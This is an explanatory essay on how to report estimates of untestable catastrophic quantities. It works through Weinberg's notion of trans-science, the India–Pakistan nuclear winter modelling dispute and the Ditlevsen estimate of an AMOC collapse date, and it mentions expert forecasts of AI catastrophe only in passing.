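# How to report estimates of catastrophic quantities that can never be tested

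## What makes a catastrophic quantity untestable, and what can a number about it mean?

A quantity is untestable if people can never observe its true value, or can observe it only too late to correct an estimate. Many of the most important numbers about catastrophes are untestable because the events are rare or have never happened, and because people usually want the number so that they can prevent the event that would reveal it. Nuclear engineers, climate scientists, epidemiologists and, more recently, researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have published such numbers and argued over them.

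Four questions show the range. How far would temperatures fall after a nuclear war? When, if ever, will the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north, collapse? How did the virus behind COVID-19 first reach people? How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe? The questions about the ocean and the virus have definite answers, even if nobody ever learns them, and so does the question about cooling once somebody specifies the war. The answer to the question about AI would be a probability, and people disagree about whether such a probability has a true value.

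### Four obstacles to a test

Nuclear winter is the feared cooling that would follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities rose into the stratosphere, stayed there for years and dimmed the sun. Fully testing any estimate of this cooling would require a nuclear war, so the experiment is intolerable. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces the chain of causes from the detonations through fires, soot and its transport in the air to climate, ecosystems and society. The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon writes in *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a lecture announcement from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), that estimates of the deaths range from none to the population of the Earth. Deaths from blast, burns and prompt radiation are relatively easy to compute, and could reach hundreds of millions.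 Deaths from the changed climate and the breakdown of society are hard to predict, and could be ten times as many. The one natural experiment that was physically similar, the asteroid impact of 66 million years ago, was a more extreme shock and killed off about three quarters of known species.

There is only one Atlantic, so nobody can watch a hundred of them warm and count how many lose their overturning circulation (the AMOC) by 2100. Direct measurements of the AMOC also cover only some 20 years. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, report on a workshop of 61 experts who broadly agreed that this is too short to separate a weakening caused by human activity from natural variation. Caesar (2026), in *The AMOC is weakening*, accepts that limit but still concludes from several indirect lines of evidence that the slowing is under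 way. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) examines whether anyone could use observations to anticipate an irreversible transition before the point of no return. An answer that came after that point would settle the scientific question, but too late to serve as a warning.

Some of the evidence about how COVID-19 began is missing. A World Health Organization (WHO) panel of 27 experts, known as SAGO, concluded that the available evidence leans towards a spillover from animals. WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and biosafety at the city's laboratories, but China had not shared them (WHO, 2025). In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the panel's members wrote that without more data there can be no certainty about when, where and how the virus entered the human population. The White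 House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the argument revived in July 2026 with the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, a leading US health official at the time. Withheld records may still come out, but if nobody sampled an animal that a trader sold in December 2019, it is too late to do so now.

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI concern technology that does not exist yet. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey, asked specialists how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people. In LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives 10 percent by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2 percent if it is slow. "Rapid" means systems that match or surpass the best humans across cognitive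 and physical tasks. Researchers run experiments on today's systems, but the forecast is about their successors. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether and how present capabilities and tendencies would scale up to a loss of human control.

These obstacles overlap. A nuclear war would also be a single event, and it would be just as unacceptable to cause an AI catastrophe as an experiment.

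### Untestable by degrees

A quantity can be partly testable. The cooling after a nuclear war depends on a series of steps, and researchers can test several of them separately. Toon lists some candidates: satellite surveys of the volume and type of buildings would improve estimates of how much there is to burn, aircraft measurements of wildfire smoke would show how high smoke rises, and measurements of smoke from burning buildings would show what it consists of. According to CISAC, no measurements of the last kind exist at present.

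Some links in the chain are better understood than others. The National Academies consider the ability to simulate the climate relatively robust, but the understanding of war scenarios, fires, ecosystems and social responses much weaker. Uncertainty accumulates from one link to the next, so understanding one link well does little to reduce the total uncertainty. Even when a link can be tested, the test conditions may differ from those being estimated. Records of past city fires exist, for example, but building materials, city layouts and fire safety standards have changed since, so the old fires may be poor guides to new ones.

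In *Science and trans-science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) called questions of this kind trans-scientific. They are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

Weinberg's best-known example starts from high-dose experiments showing that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, roughly the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies then accepted for the public, would raise the rate by half a percent. Weinberg reported that detecting so small a rise would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 percent confidence level, or 195 million at 60 percent. The numbers are so large because, with random variation, an effect half as large takes about four times as many animals to detect. Raising the dose thirtyfold should therefore cut the number needed by a factor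 of about 900, which is consistent with Weinberg's figure of about 10 million mice for that case. Researchers would still have to extrapolate the result from mice to humans.

Another of Weinberg's examples comes closer to the four questions above. Engineers estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by drawing a tree of component failures and combining the measured reliability of each part. Weinberg gives a typical result as one in ten million per reactor per year. He objected that nobody can prove the tree includes every way a reactor can fail, and that nobody can check the total directly, which would mean something like running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even that test would settle little, because at the calculated rate it would produce one accident on average, with a better than one-in-three chance of producing none.

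The reactor example also shows that closely related questions can differ in whether they can be answered. Weinberg thought no expert would dispute that a catastrophe would follow if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, unless further countermeasures were in place. But well-qualified experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together, and he regarded that question as unanswerable.

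Weinberg distinguished questions that are too expensive to answer, like the one about the mice, from questions whose subject matter is too variable, especially the behaviour of particular people. President Kennedy had to estimate what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis, and no social science could have told him. Any estimate of the damage from a nuclear war includes this type of guess, about who would fire how many weapons at what. Weinberg also included questions of value, such as which branch of science deserves more money. These fit his own definition poorly because they are not about facts, and what follows does not cover them. His list omits past events whose traces have vanished.

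Harvey Brooks, replying in the same journal, also under the heading *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that the examples mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The distinction is useful, although it can be hard to tell in advance which kind a question is. The composition of smoke from burning buildings is clearly a question of the second kind. A question can also matter less because the world changes. Weinberg recalled that the dispute over radiation limits around nuclear plants eased once engineers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the permitted amount, because the experts no longer disagreed when emissions were near zero.

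### What a number can mean

People estimate untestable quantities in two main ways. A model-based estimate, such as the reactor figure of one in ten million, is calculated from explicit equations, data and assumptions. A judgement-based estimate, such as the LEAP experts' 10 percent, is a person's or panel's view of how likely or how large something is.

A critic of a model-based estimate can find the assumption that most affects the result, change it and rerun the calculation, whereas a critic of a judgement can only ask for the reasons behind it. But a person forming a judgement can allow for things that nobody knows how to write as an equation, including the possibility that the best available model is wrong. A model's error bars do not cover that possibility, because they show only how much the output moves when the inputs vary within the model. A type of reactor failure that no one thought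 of is not among those inputs.

Calculations also depend on judgement. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal takes a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the numbers of deaths follow a regular statistical curve, and extends the curve to the number of deaths that would mean human extinction. The result is a chance of 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack causes human extinction in the next 50 years. The data cover about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the number of deaths, and the extension covers seven more. If the curve falls very slightly more steeply in that range, the estimate drops by a factor of a thousand or more. Assuming that the curve continues unchanged is a judgement, because there are no data there to check it against. titotal thinks such estimates are too uncertain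 to inform anyone, a question this section leaves open.

An estimate can be uncertain because the world itself varies (aleatory uncertainty, or randomness) or because people do not know enough about it (epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance). Whether rain falls on a burning city on the day of an attack is randomness. How much soot a tonne of burning office block gives off is ignorance, which measurements could reduce. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, make the distinction depend on the modeller. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory otherwise. In practice the two are mixed. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example of wind on a building, which is random, but whose statistics engineers learn from a limited record, so their description of the randomness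 contains ignorance too. In the case of COVID-19, any part chance played was over by the end of 2019, so the remaining uncertainty is all ignorance.

A probability can be read as a frequency or as a degree of belief. Read as a frequency, a 10 percent chance of rain means that it rains on a tenth of days like this one. Read as a degree of belief, it means that a person would think ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Hickey and Langley (2023), in *A Method for Probabilistic Analysis in Structural Dynamics*, note that the philosophical debate between these readings continues, and that frequencies suit randomness while ignorance is clearly subjective. There is no collection of similar centuries in which to count AI catastrophes, and the virus emerged once, so probabilities about such things can only be degrees of belief, however precisely they are calculated.

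Two people can hold the same degree of belief on very different grounds. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) separates direct uncertainty, about the quantity itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the knowledge behind it. A 10 percent chance based on thousands of insurance records and a 10 percent chance someone offers after a minute's thought express the same direct uncertainty, so a reader who sees only "10 percent" cannot tell them apart.

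People who forecast often can be checked for calibration, which is agreement between their stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the days to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, about 30 percent are wet. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusual accuracy on questions that have since been resolved. But *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which presents the results of a 2022 tournament between superforecasters and subject experts, describes that record as covering short time horizons. Nobody has been able to observe whether skill at questions about next year carries over to questions about 2100.

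A bound, meaning a value that the quantity is argued not to exceed or fall below, is sometimes easier to defend than an estimate. titotal's example is the population of Tanzania. A person who has never looked it up still knows that it is less than 20 billion and more than 10,000, which limits how wrong their guess can be. Logic supplies a few bounds for catastrophes as well. The probability that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 cannot be higher than the probability that any cause does, and the LEAP medians for a world of rapid progress are consistent with this, at 10 percent for AI and 15 percent for any cause. A useful lower bound is much harder to find. Nothing in the question itself rules out either one in a hundred or one in a billion, so a person could be wrong by a factor of ten million.

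### Why the usual corrections are weak

Scientists usually learn they are wrong when others fail to repeat a result or when a prediction fails. Both checks still apply to untestable quantities, but they are weak.

If a second team runs another climate model with the same quantity of smoke and finds the same cooling, it has ruled out some mistakes in the first team's calculation but learned nothing about whether the quantity of smoke was right. The National Academies found too little comprehensive testing of models in this field and recommended intercomparison projects, in which different groups run their models on a common set of cases. These projects reveal where models differ, but not errors that all the models share. People's estimates can also agree without being independent. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who puts the risk from some new danger at 5 percent. Others remember the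 figure when asked for their own estimates, and eventually 5 percent becomes the moderate position of the whole community. A survey would then find agreement that came from a single guess.

We learn even less when a predicted catastrophe does not happen. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent and the median expert put it at 6 percent. They therefore gave survival chances of 99 and 94 percent, so if humanity survives, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 99/94, or about 1.05. Extinction would favour the experts by six to one, but nobody would be alive to compare the forecasts. If two weather forecasters put the daily chance of rain in a desert town at 1 and 6 percent, a year of records would be enough to tell which was more accurate, because one would expect about 4 wet days and the other about 22.

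Warnings are also hard to test because people may act on them. If governments cut their arsenals after an alarming estimate and no war follows, we cannot tell from the peace whether the estimate was sound or exaggerated. Waiting for conclusive data on AI may leave society exposed, but policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

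A wrong number about nuclear winter or AI can stay in circulation for decades because, unlike a weather forecast, it isn't soon checked against what happens. Any correction has to come mostly from the way researchers report it and from the people who review it. Weinberg thought that scientists in this position had one crucial task, to make clear where science ends and trans-science begins, and that they were not good at it. In his day, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin fought bitterly with most nuclear scientists over low-level radiation, and neither side was quite willing to say that the question could not be resolved.

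## What did the nuclear winter dispute show about long chains of models?

Scientists estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war by using a chain of calculations, each of which takes the previous result as its input. They have built such chains since 1983, when a group of them first warned of a nuclear winter. A more recent dispute best shows how the chains behave. Two teams simulated the same small war between India and Pakistan with the same climate model, but one calculated the coldest years in a millennium and the other found no nuclear winter.

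### From targets to deaths

The chain begins with the modeller's assumptions about how many weapons explode, how powerful they are and what they hit. A bomb over a dense city burns far more than one over a desert airfield. The next step is to estimate the fuel, which is the weight of wood, plastic, paper and furnishings on each square metre of ground. The modeller then has to decide how the fire behaves. It may smoulder under rubble, spread as a front driven by the wind, or merge with other fires into a firestorm, a stationary blaze whose rising hot air draws in wind from every side.

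Some of the fuel becomes soot, black particles that absorb sunlight. The soot's effect on the climate depends heavily on how high it rises. Rain washes most soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins about 12 kilometres up, or higher in the tropics, has no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot also warms in the sun, heats the air around it and rises with that air, so starting a few kilometres higher can keep it in the atmosphere for years instead of weeks.

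A climate model then calculates the cooling and the loss of rain, crop models estimate the resulting loss of harvests, and a last step estimates the deaths from that loss. This last step depends on how people store, trade and ration food, and on what they plant instead. A death toll that leaves out these responses is an estimate of how many would die if nobody adapted.

A small calculation shows how uncertainty grows along a chain of models. Suppose we know five of the early quantities only to within a factor of two either way. The middle values here are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not anyone's estimates.

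| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities that burn | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Area burned in each (km²) | 6.5 | 13 | 26 |
| Fuel burned (g/cm²) | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Share of that fuel that becomes soot | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| **Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes)** | **0.05** | **1.7** | **53** |

The extremes differ by a factor of about 1,000, although no single input varies by more than a factor of four. Reaching either extreme would require all five errors to be large and to push the result in the same direction, which is very unlikely. If the errors are independent and each range covers 90 percent of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel. The 90 percent range for the result then runs from about 0.35 to 7.8 million tonnes, a factor of 22. Adding three equally uncertain steps, for cooling,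 crops and deaths, would widen that only to a factor of 50.

Real chains are worse than this because their errors are not independent. More fuel makes more soot and also a hotter fire, which lifts the soot higher, so a modeller who overestimates the fuel is likely to overestimate both. Some links are also not simple multiplications. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, put 12 and then 24 million tonnes of soot into a Canadian climate model. Doubling the soot raised the peak amount above about 15 kilometres from 2.0 to 5.2 million tonnes and more than tripled the average cooling in years 6 to 15, from 0.17 to 0.62 °C. According to the National Academies, the effect may level off with much larger quantities, because once smoke is thick enough, adding more makes little difference to the sunlight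 below.

### The same war in the same climate model

*Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) calculated the effects of a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 weapons over cities. Each weapon has a yield of 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumed the same 100 weapons. Both teams used the Community Earth System Model, a standard simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. The Los Alamos team ran it twice, once with soot from its own fire simulation and once with soot like that used by Mills and colleagues.

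| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues, own soot | Reisner and colleagues, soot as in Mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soot entered (million tonnes) | 5 | 3.7 | 5 |
| Height at the start | 9–13.5 km | Mostly below 12 km | About 9–13 km |
| Time for the soot to fall by 63% | 8.7 years, after early rain | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Effect on temperature | Coldest averages in 1,000 years; cooling for over 25 years | Much smaller; detectable for up to 5 years | Similar to earlier studies; a decade or longer |

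Researchers have to enter the amount of soot and its starting height into the climate model, because the model doesn't simulate the explosions or the fires. The two teams obtained these numbers in very different ways.

Mills and colleagues took their figure of 5 million tonnes of soot from a 2007 estimate by Toon and others, who had combined population density, fuel per person, the 13 square kilometres that burned at Hiroshima and an allowance for soot lost to rain. Toon and others had little data on fuel in South Asian cities, so they halved figures for the developed world. Mills and colleagues put the soot into their model as an even layer. Hess (2020), who compares the two studies in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict Between India and Pakistan*, explains that the layer's height matched simulations of the smoke over Hamburg in the Second World War and over a Canadian wildfire in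 2001. In the model, about 60 to 70 percent of the soot reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks.

Los Alamos used a fire model to produce both numbers. Its team simulated the fireball, the ignition and 40 minutes of burning, then used the resulting soot as input to the climate model. Most of the soot stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78 percent within two months.

In the run in the last column, the Los Alamos team entered 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres and reproduced the severe cooling that it was disputing. So the teams had no serious disagreement about how the climate responds to a given layer of soot. The amount of soot can explain little of the difference between their results, since 3.7 million tonnes is only a quarter less than 5 million. Nearly all the difference came from the height of the soot, which both teams had fixed before the climate model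 ran.

Even the rough agreement on the amount of soot was partly an accident. Five million tonnes over 100 fires of 13 square kilometres each is about 0.4 grams of soot per square centimetre. Toon and others had calculated fuel loads of 12.6 to 94.5 grams per square centimetre for the 50 leading urban targets, so at most about 3 percent of their fuel became airborne soot. The Los Alamos fires had far less fuel, but the team assumed that all the carbon in whatever burned turned into soot, which it later said exaggerated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. A reader who saw only the totals would think that the teams agreed about the fires, when they disagreed about both the amount of fuel and the share of it that became soot.

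### What would burn, and how high would the smoke go?

According to a rule of thumb from the mass fires of the Second World War, a firestorm requires a fire covering at least 1.3 square kilometres, half the buildings in it burning at the same time, wind below 3.6 metres per second, and at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre (40 kilograms per square metre). By the 2007 estimate, every city in the India–Pakistan scenario has enough fuel.

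Los Alamos simulated a generic suburb of Atlanta, Georgia. Data on its buildings and vegetation were available, and according to Hess the staff of a nuclear weapons laboratory were reluctant to choose a foreign city as a target. In a comment published in 2019, the climate scientist Alan Robock and others calculated that this choice implied 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre in the 13 square kilometres around the explosion, and 0.91 across the whole simulated area of 100 square kilometres. Both figures are well below the firestorm threshold and less than a tenth of the fuel load of any city in the earlier studies. Robock's group also objected that the simulated air was dry and stable, which could hold a plume down, and that the simulation stopped after 40 minutes, although the fires at Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for many hours.

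Both teams believed they had modelled the worst case. Mills and colleagues took that to mean a firestorm, while the Los Alamos team took it to mean the fiercest fire its own model would produce, with no rubble to smother the flames and 400,000 points of ignition. Neither reading is unreasonable, but "worst case" came to describe fires that differed in fuel by more than a factor of ten.

The Los Alamos team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019) with two more simulations, one at 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre, the firestorm threshold, and one at 72, near the top of Toon's range. These produced only about two and six times as much soot as the original run at about 1 gram, because fierce fires use up the oxygen near the ground faster than fresh air can replace it. Even at the highest fuel load, only about 6 percent of the soot reached the stratosphere within the simulated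 time. The team defended the short simulation by arguing that paper and other fine fuels burn first, and that this early stage produces most of the soot that can rise high enough to affect the climate. It conceded that its original fire was not a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because concrete buildings collapse into rubble that burns poorly. It agreed that the effect of moisture needed more research.

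That concession has proved important. Dry air cools by about 10 °C for every kilometre it rises, while the air around it typically cools by about 6 °C, so a dry plume becomes 4 °C less warm relative to its surroundings with each kilometre. To climb from 1 kilometre to a tropical stratosphere at 15, it must start nearly 60 °C warmer than the surrounding air, even without mixing with cooler air. For a fire one kilometre in radius, mixing raises the requirement to about 300 °C. Simulated dry firestorm plumes fall short by a factor of two or more. In moist air, water vapour releases heat as it condenses in the rising plume, and the simulated plumes do reach the stratosphere.

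Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another US weapons laboratory, had meanwhile run its own simulations of fire plumes with moisture and fed the soot into a different climate model. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman and colleagues varied the amount of fuel burned per square centimetre. With 1 gram, rain soon removed the soot and global climate was unaffected. With 16 grams, in 100 simultaneous fires like the historical firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled, by 1 to 1.5 °C according to the news site ZME Science. The soot affected incoming sunlight for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. When the team switched off the heat from condensation, the soot settled at about 8 kilometres instead of 15.

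These results count heavily against using the dry Los Alamos plumes to rule out a nuclear winter, but they do not address the Los Alamos argument about concrete. Moist air helps a firestorm lift soot, but that does not settle whether a bombed concrete city would have a firestorm. The change from one regime to the other may also be abrupt. In simulations of extreme wildfires presented in 2026, storm clouds suddenly began to form in the plume once the fire gave off more than 50 kilowatts of heat per square metre. Estimates for city fires lie on both sides of that value, at about 20 for Hiroshima, 40 for the Los Alamos simulation and 70 for Hamburg. The wildfire threshold may not apply to cities, but if cities have their own, the average of a high and a low estimate may describe a fire that rarely happens.

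### The input that carries the result

The Los Alamos and Livermore results nearly agree where their inputs match. With about 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, Los Alamos found a small effect on global climate and Livermore found none. With 16 grams and moist air, Livermore found cooling. Each team presented its result as the effect of a war, but the result held only for a certain fuel load in a certain atmosphere. Much of the dispute was about how much material would burn in a few dozen cities, and surveys and fire experiments could narrow the range of estimates.

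Dropping that condition can make a split result look like a confirmation. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) lists the Livermore paper among several simulations that found results very similar to the Robock group's own. This is fair for the runs with plenty of fuel, but not for the run with 1 gram. Some of the other agreement is also narrower than it looks. Robock's group in 2007, a Swiss-led group in 2013 and Mills's group in 2014 used three different climate models, but all three assumed 5 million tonnes of soot, so their agreement supports only the link from soot to climate.

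Estimates also varied at the climate link of the chain. From the same starting amount of soot, the main runs of Mills and colleagues had 1.1 million tonnes still aloft ten years after the war, Robock's had 0.54 million, and the 2013 study had between 0.07 and 0.14 million, a range of up to sixteenfold. Part of this range comes from details that few readers would think to ask about. Robock's model treated fresh soot as water-repellent for about the first day, so rain removed hardly any. Mills's soot attracted water from the start, and about 28 percent was gone within months.

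Estimates for a large war depend on a chosen input in the same way. A 1990 assessment that Cheung and colleagues cite estimated that a full-scale war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact could have produced 20 to 290 million tonnes of soot. Most climate studies of such a war use 150 million. Soviet scientists used that figure in a 1983 simulation to represent the soot from about a third of the US and Soviet arsenals. The world's arsenals have since shrunk more than sixfold. Robock and colleagues maintain that today's arsenals could still produce that much soot, but a reader who learns only that several models give freezing summers cannot tell that the result depends on the amount of soot assumed.

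A report on a long chain of models should therefore name the input that most changes the result, say who chose it and on what evidence, and show the result for other defensible values. If another team has reached the opposite conclusion, researchers should run their own model with that team's inputs, as Los Alamos did. For the India–Pakistan war, a fair summary might be: "If 100 cities burn at once in moist air, the effect on global climate is negligible with 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre and 1 degree or more with 16 grams; researchers dispute which figure is closer to the truth." This is less memorable than a forecast of famine or a claim that nuclear winter is a myth, but people on both sides could accept it. They also largely agree on what they don't know. Robock and colleagues list the fuel in target areas, the spread of urban fires and the height of the soot among their open questions.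 The Los Alamos reply says that researchers must fill critical gaps before anyone can meaningfully assess the probability of a global nuclear winter.

### The National Academies' review

The US Congress ordered an independent review of the science, which the National Academies published in June 2025. The committee set out four scenarios for future modelling: an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, a more limited strategic exchange of 400, a regional war using 150, and a single detonation. It assumed that countries would use about half of their stockpiles, whereas some earlier studies had assumed they would use all of them. The committee's remit did not include radioactive fallout.

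The committee ran no models and linked none of its four war scenarios to an outcome, so it gives no estimate of how cold the world would get after the 150-warhead war. It singled out two areas among the weaker links: fire and emissions, where Los Alamos and its critics disagree, and the effects on food and society, which depend on what people do. The National Academies call it a paradox that policymakers most need answers where uncertainty is greatest.

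The committee's decision not to give a figure is defensible. People would soon have quoted any figure from such a committee without its conditions, and the India–Pakistan dispute shows how much the conditions matter. But the committee also declined to rank its many recommendations, so readers learn that nearly every link needs work but not which improvement would narrow the final range most. For a regional war, the published simulations already suggest a candidate, which is a better estimate of the fuel that would burn in the likely target cities.

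The committee recommended intercomparison projects that would each find lower and upper bounds for the output of one link in the chain. Those bounds would become the inputs for the next link. For example, fire modellers would give climate modellers a low and a high case for soot. If the climate models then disagreed for the same case, differences between the fire models could not be the cause. The committee also wants modellers to vary the height, quantity and composition of the smoke instead of relying on simple assumptions. As the table of five factors above shows, if every link passes on only its extremes, the final range approaches a factor of 1,000 rather than 22, so someone also has to estimate how likely the extremes are to occur together.

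### New results and the United Nations panel

Research in 2026 drew attention to another input, where the weapons explode. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports simulations that Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented in May. In them, a relatively small war between India and Pakistan did as much damage to the ozone layer as a larger one between the United States and Russia. If other models produce the same result, the number of warheads is a poor guide to the harm. The result still depends on soot reaching the stratosphere, so the unsettled questions about fuel and plumes apply to it too.

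The United Nations is preparing its own assessment. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to set up an independent scientific panel on the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war, from the first days to decades later (UN disarmament office, UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The campaign group UNA-UK reports that 144 countries supported the resolution. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, China voted for it, and the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained (Reaching Critical Will, *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*).

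The panel's 21 members first met in September 2025. Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair and Nagasaki doctor who survived the atomic bombing, said they hoped to show that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race, according to The Japan Times. No published chain of models establishes that, and the panel had not yet done its assessment when he spoke. It consulted governments, scientists and campaigners in New York in April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). In November, the scientists' organisation Pugwash described the work as still under way in *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

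The report is due in 2027 and will be the first broad United Nations study of the subject since 1988. New measurements may not arrive in time. In the October 2026 lecture notice from CISAC, Toon complains that no US federal agency has set up the research programme the National Academies recommended. Without better data on what cities contain and how they burn, the panel can compare the existing calculations but will have little basis for choosing between their inputs.

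## Can the date of a climate tipping point be calculated?

In July 2023, two researchers at the University of Copenhagen estimated that the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) would collapse around the middle of this century. Their 95 percent interval, as later corrected, runs from 2037 to 2109. They calculated the date from one equation and 150 years of sea temperatures, whereas estimates of nuclear winter come from a long chain of models. Critics have since changed nearly every part of the calculation to see how much the date changes.

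### Why recovery slows near a threshold

*Connecting complex and simplified models of tipping elements* describes a tipping point as a critical threshold in some outside influence, beyond which a small further change can move a system from one stable state to another. For the AMOC, modellers usually take that influence to be fresh water entering the North Atlantic. The current carries salty water north, where it cools, becomes dense and sinks. Fresh water makes the surface water less dense, so less of it sinks. This weakens the current, which then brings less salt north, so the sinking weakens further.

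Other processes outweigh this feedback, but by a shrinking margin as the system nears the threshold, so it takes longer to recover from a small disturbance such as an unusually mild winter. Scientists call this critical slowing down. It raises the variance of a series of measurements, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. It also raises the autocorrelation, meaning how closely each month's value resembles the previous month's, because more of the previous month's disturbance is still present.

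Suppose a disturbance fades at a rate α per year, so that a fraction exp(−αt) of it remains after t years, and suppose that random disturbances of constant strength σ keep arriving. Then:

variance = σ² / 2α

month-to-month autocorrelation = exp(−α/12)

In a fold bifurcation, the simplest kind of tipping point, α is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. The table starts from α = 3.06 per year, the value the Copenhagen estimate implies for the AMOC before 1924.

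| Share of the way to the threshold | Time for a disturbance to shrink by 63% | Variance, compared with the start | Month-to-month autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9 months | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 7.8 months | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 12 months | 3.2 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 39 months | 10 | 0.97 |

Most of the change comes late, so an early warning depends on fairly small differences, which take a long record to measure. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found that these signals gave up to 250 years of warning in a full climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

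### From sea temperatures to a year

Continuous measurements of the current began only in 2004, so *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses sea-surface temperatures as a stand-in, or fingerprint. These are monthly temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar gyre, a region of the northern North Atlantic that receives less heat when the current weakens. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen removed the seasonal cycle, then subtracted twice the average warming of the world's oceans, because they judged that global warming alone would heat this region about twice as fast as the average.

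They assumed that the fingerprint, X, obeys this equation:

dX = −[A(X − m)² + λ] dt + σ dB

The last term stands for random disturbances. A sets the speed of the system, and m is the level at which its stable state disappears. λ is the unknown outside influence, which is negative while the AMOC is stable and reaches zero at the tipping point. The recovery rate is α = 2√(A|λ|). The calculation assumes that λ was constant until some starting year and has risen linearly towards zero since. The square of α therefore falls linearly too, and the tipping date is the year it reaches zero.

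They estimated the year in two ways. First, they measured variance and autocorrelation in a moving window and fitted the line. The best fit had a window of 55 years, a start in 1924 and a tipping date 133 years later, in 2057. The last window is centred in the early 1990s, so the line extends more than 60 years beyond its last point. The second method, maximum likelihood, finds the parameter values that make the observed sequence of temperatures most probable. It gave 2065.

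To obtain the interval, the Ditlevsens used their fitted equation to simulate 1,000 artificial temperature records, estimated a tipping date from each, and took the range that contained 95 percent of the dates. Every one of those records came from a world in which the equation is true and a tipping point lies ahead. The interval from 2037 to 2109 therefore shows how much chance fluctuations could shift the estimate if all of the following hold:

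- The AMOC has a fold-type tipping point ahead of it, and the equation describes it well even decades before it gets there.
- The outside influence has risen in a straight line since 1924 and will continue to do so.
- The random disturbances have constant strength and no memory from one month to the next.
- The fingerprint tracks the AMOC.
- The recorded temperatures became more variable because the ocean did, and not because people measured it differently.

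The Ditlevsens wrote that their results assume the model is "approximately correct" and that other mechanisms would increase the uncertainty. In the same passage, they predicted with "high confidence" tipping as soon as mid-century.

In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer warned that giving the year 2057 suggested unwarranted precision and invited misleading headlines, and the authors changed the abstract to "around mid-century". Another objected that the interval depended on the straight-line assumption. The authors called this the Achilles' heel of any confidence interval, because they could calculate confidence within a model but not the reliability of the model itself.

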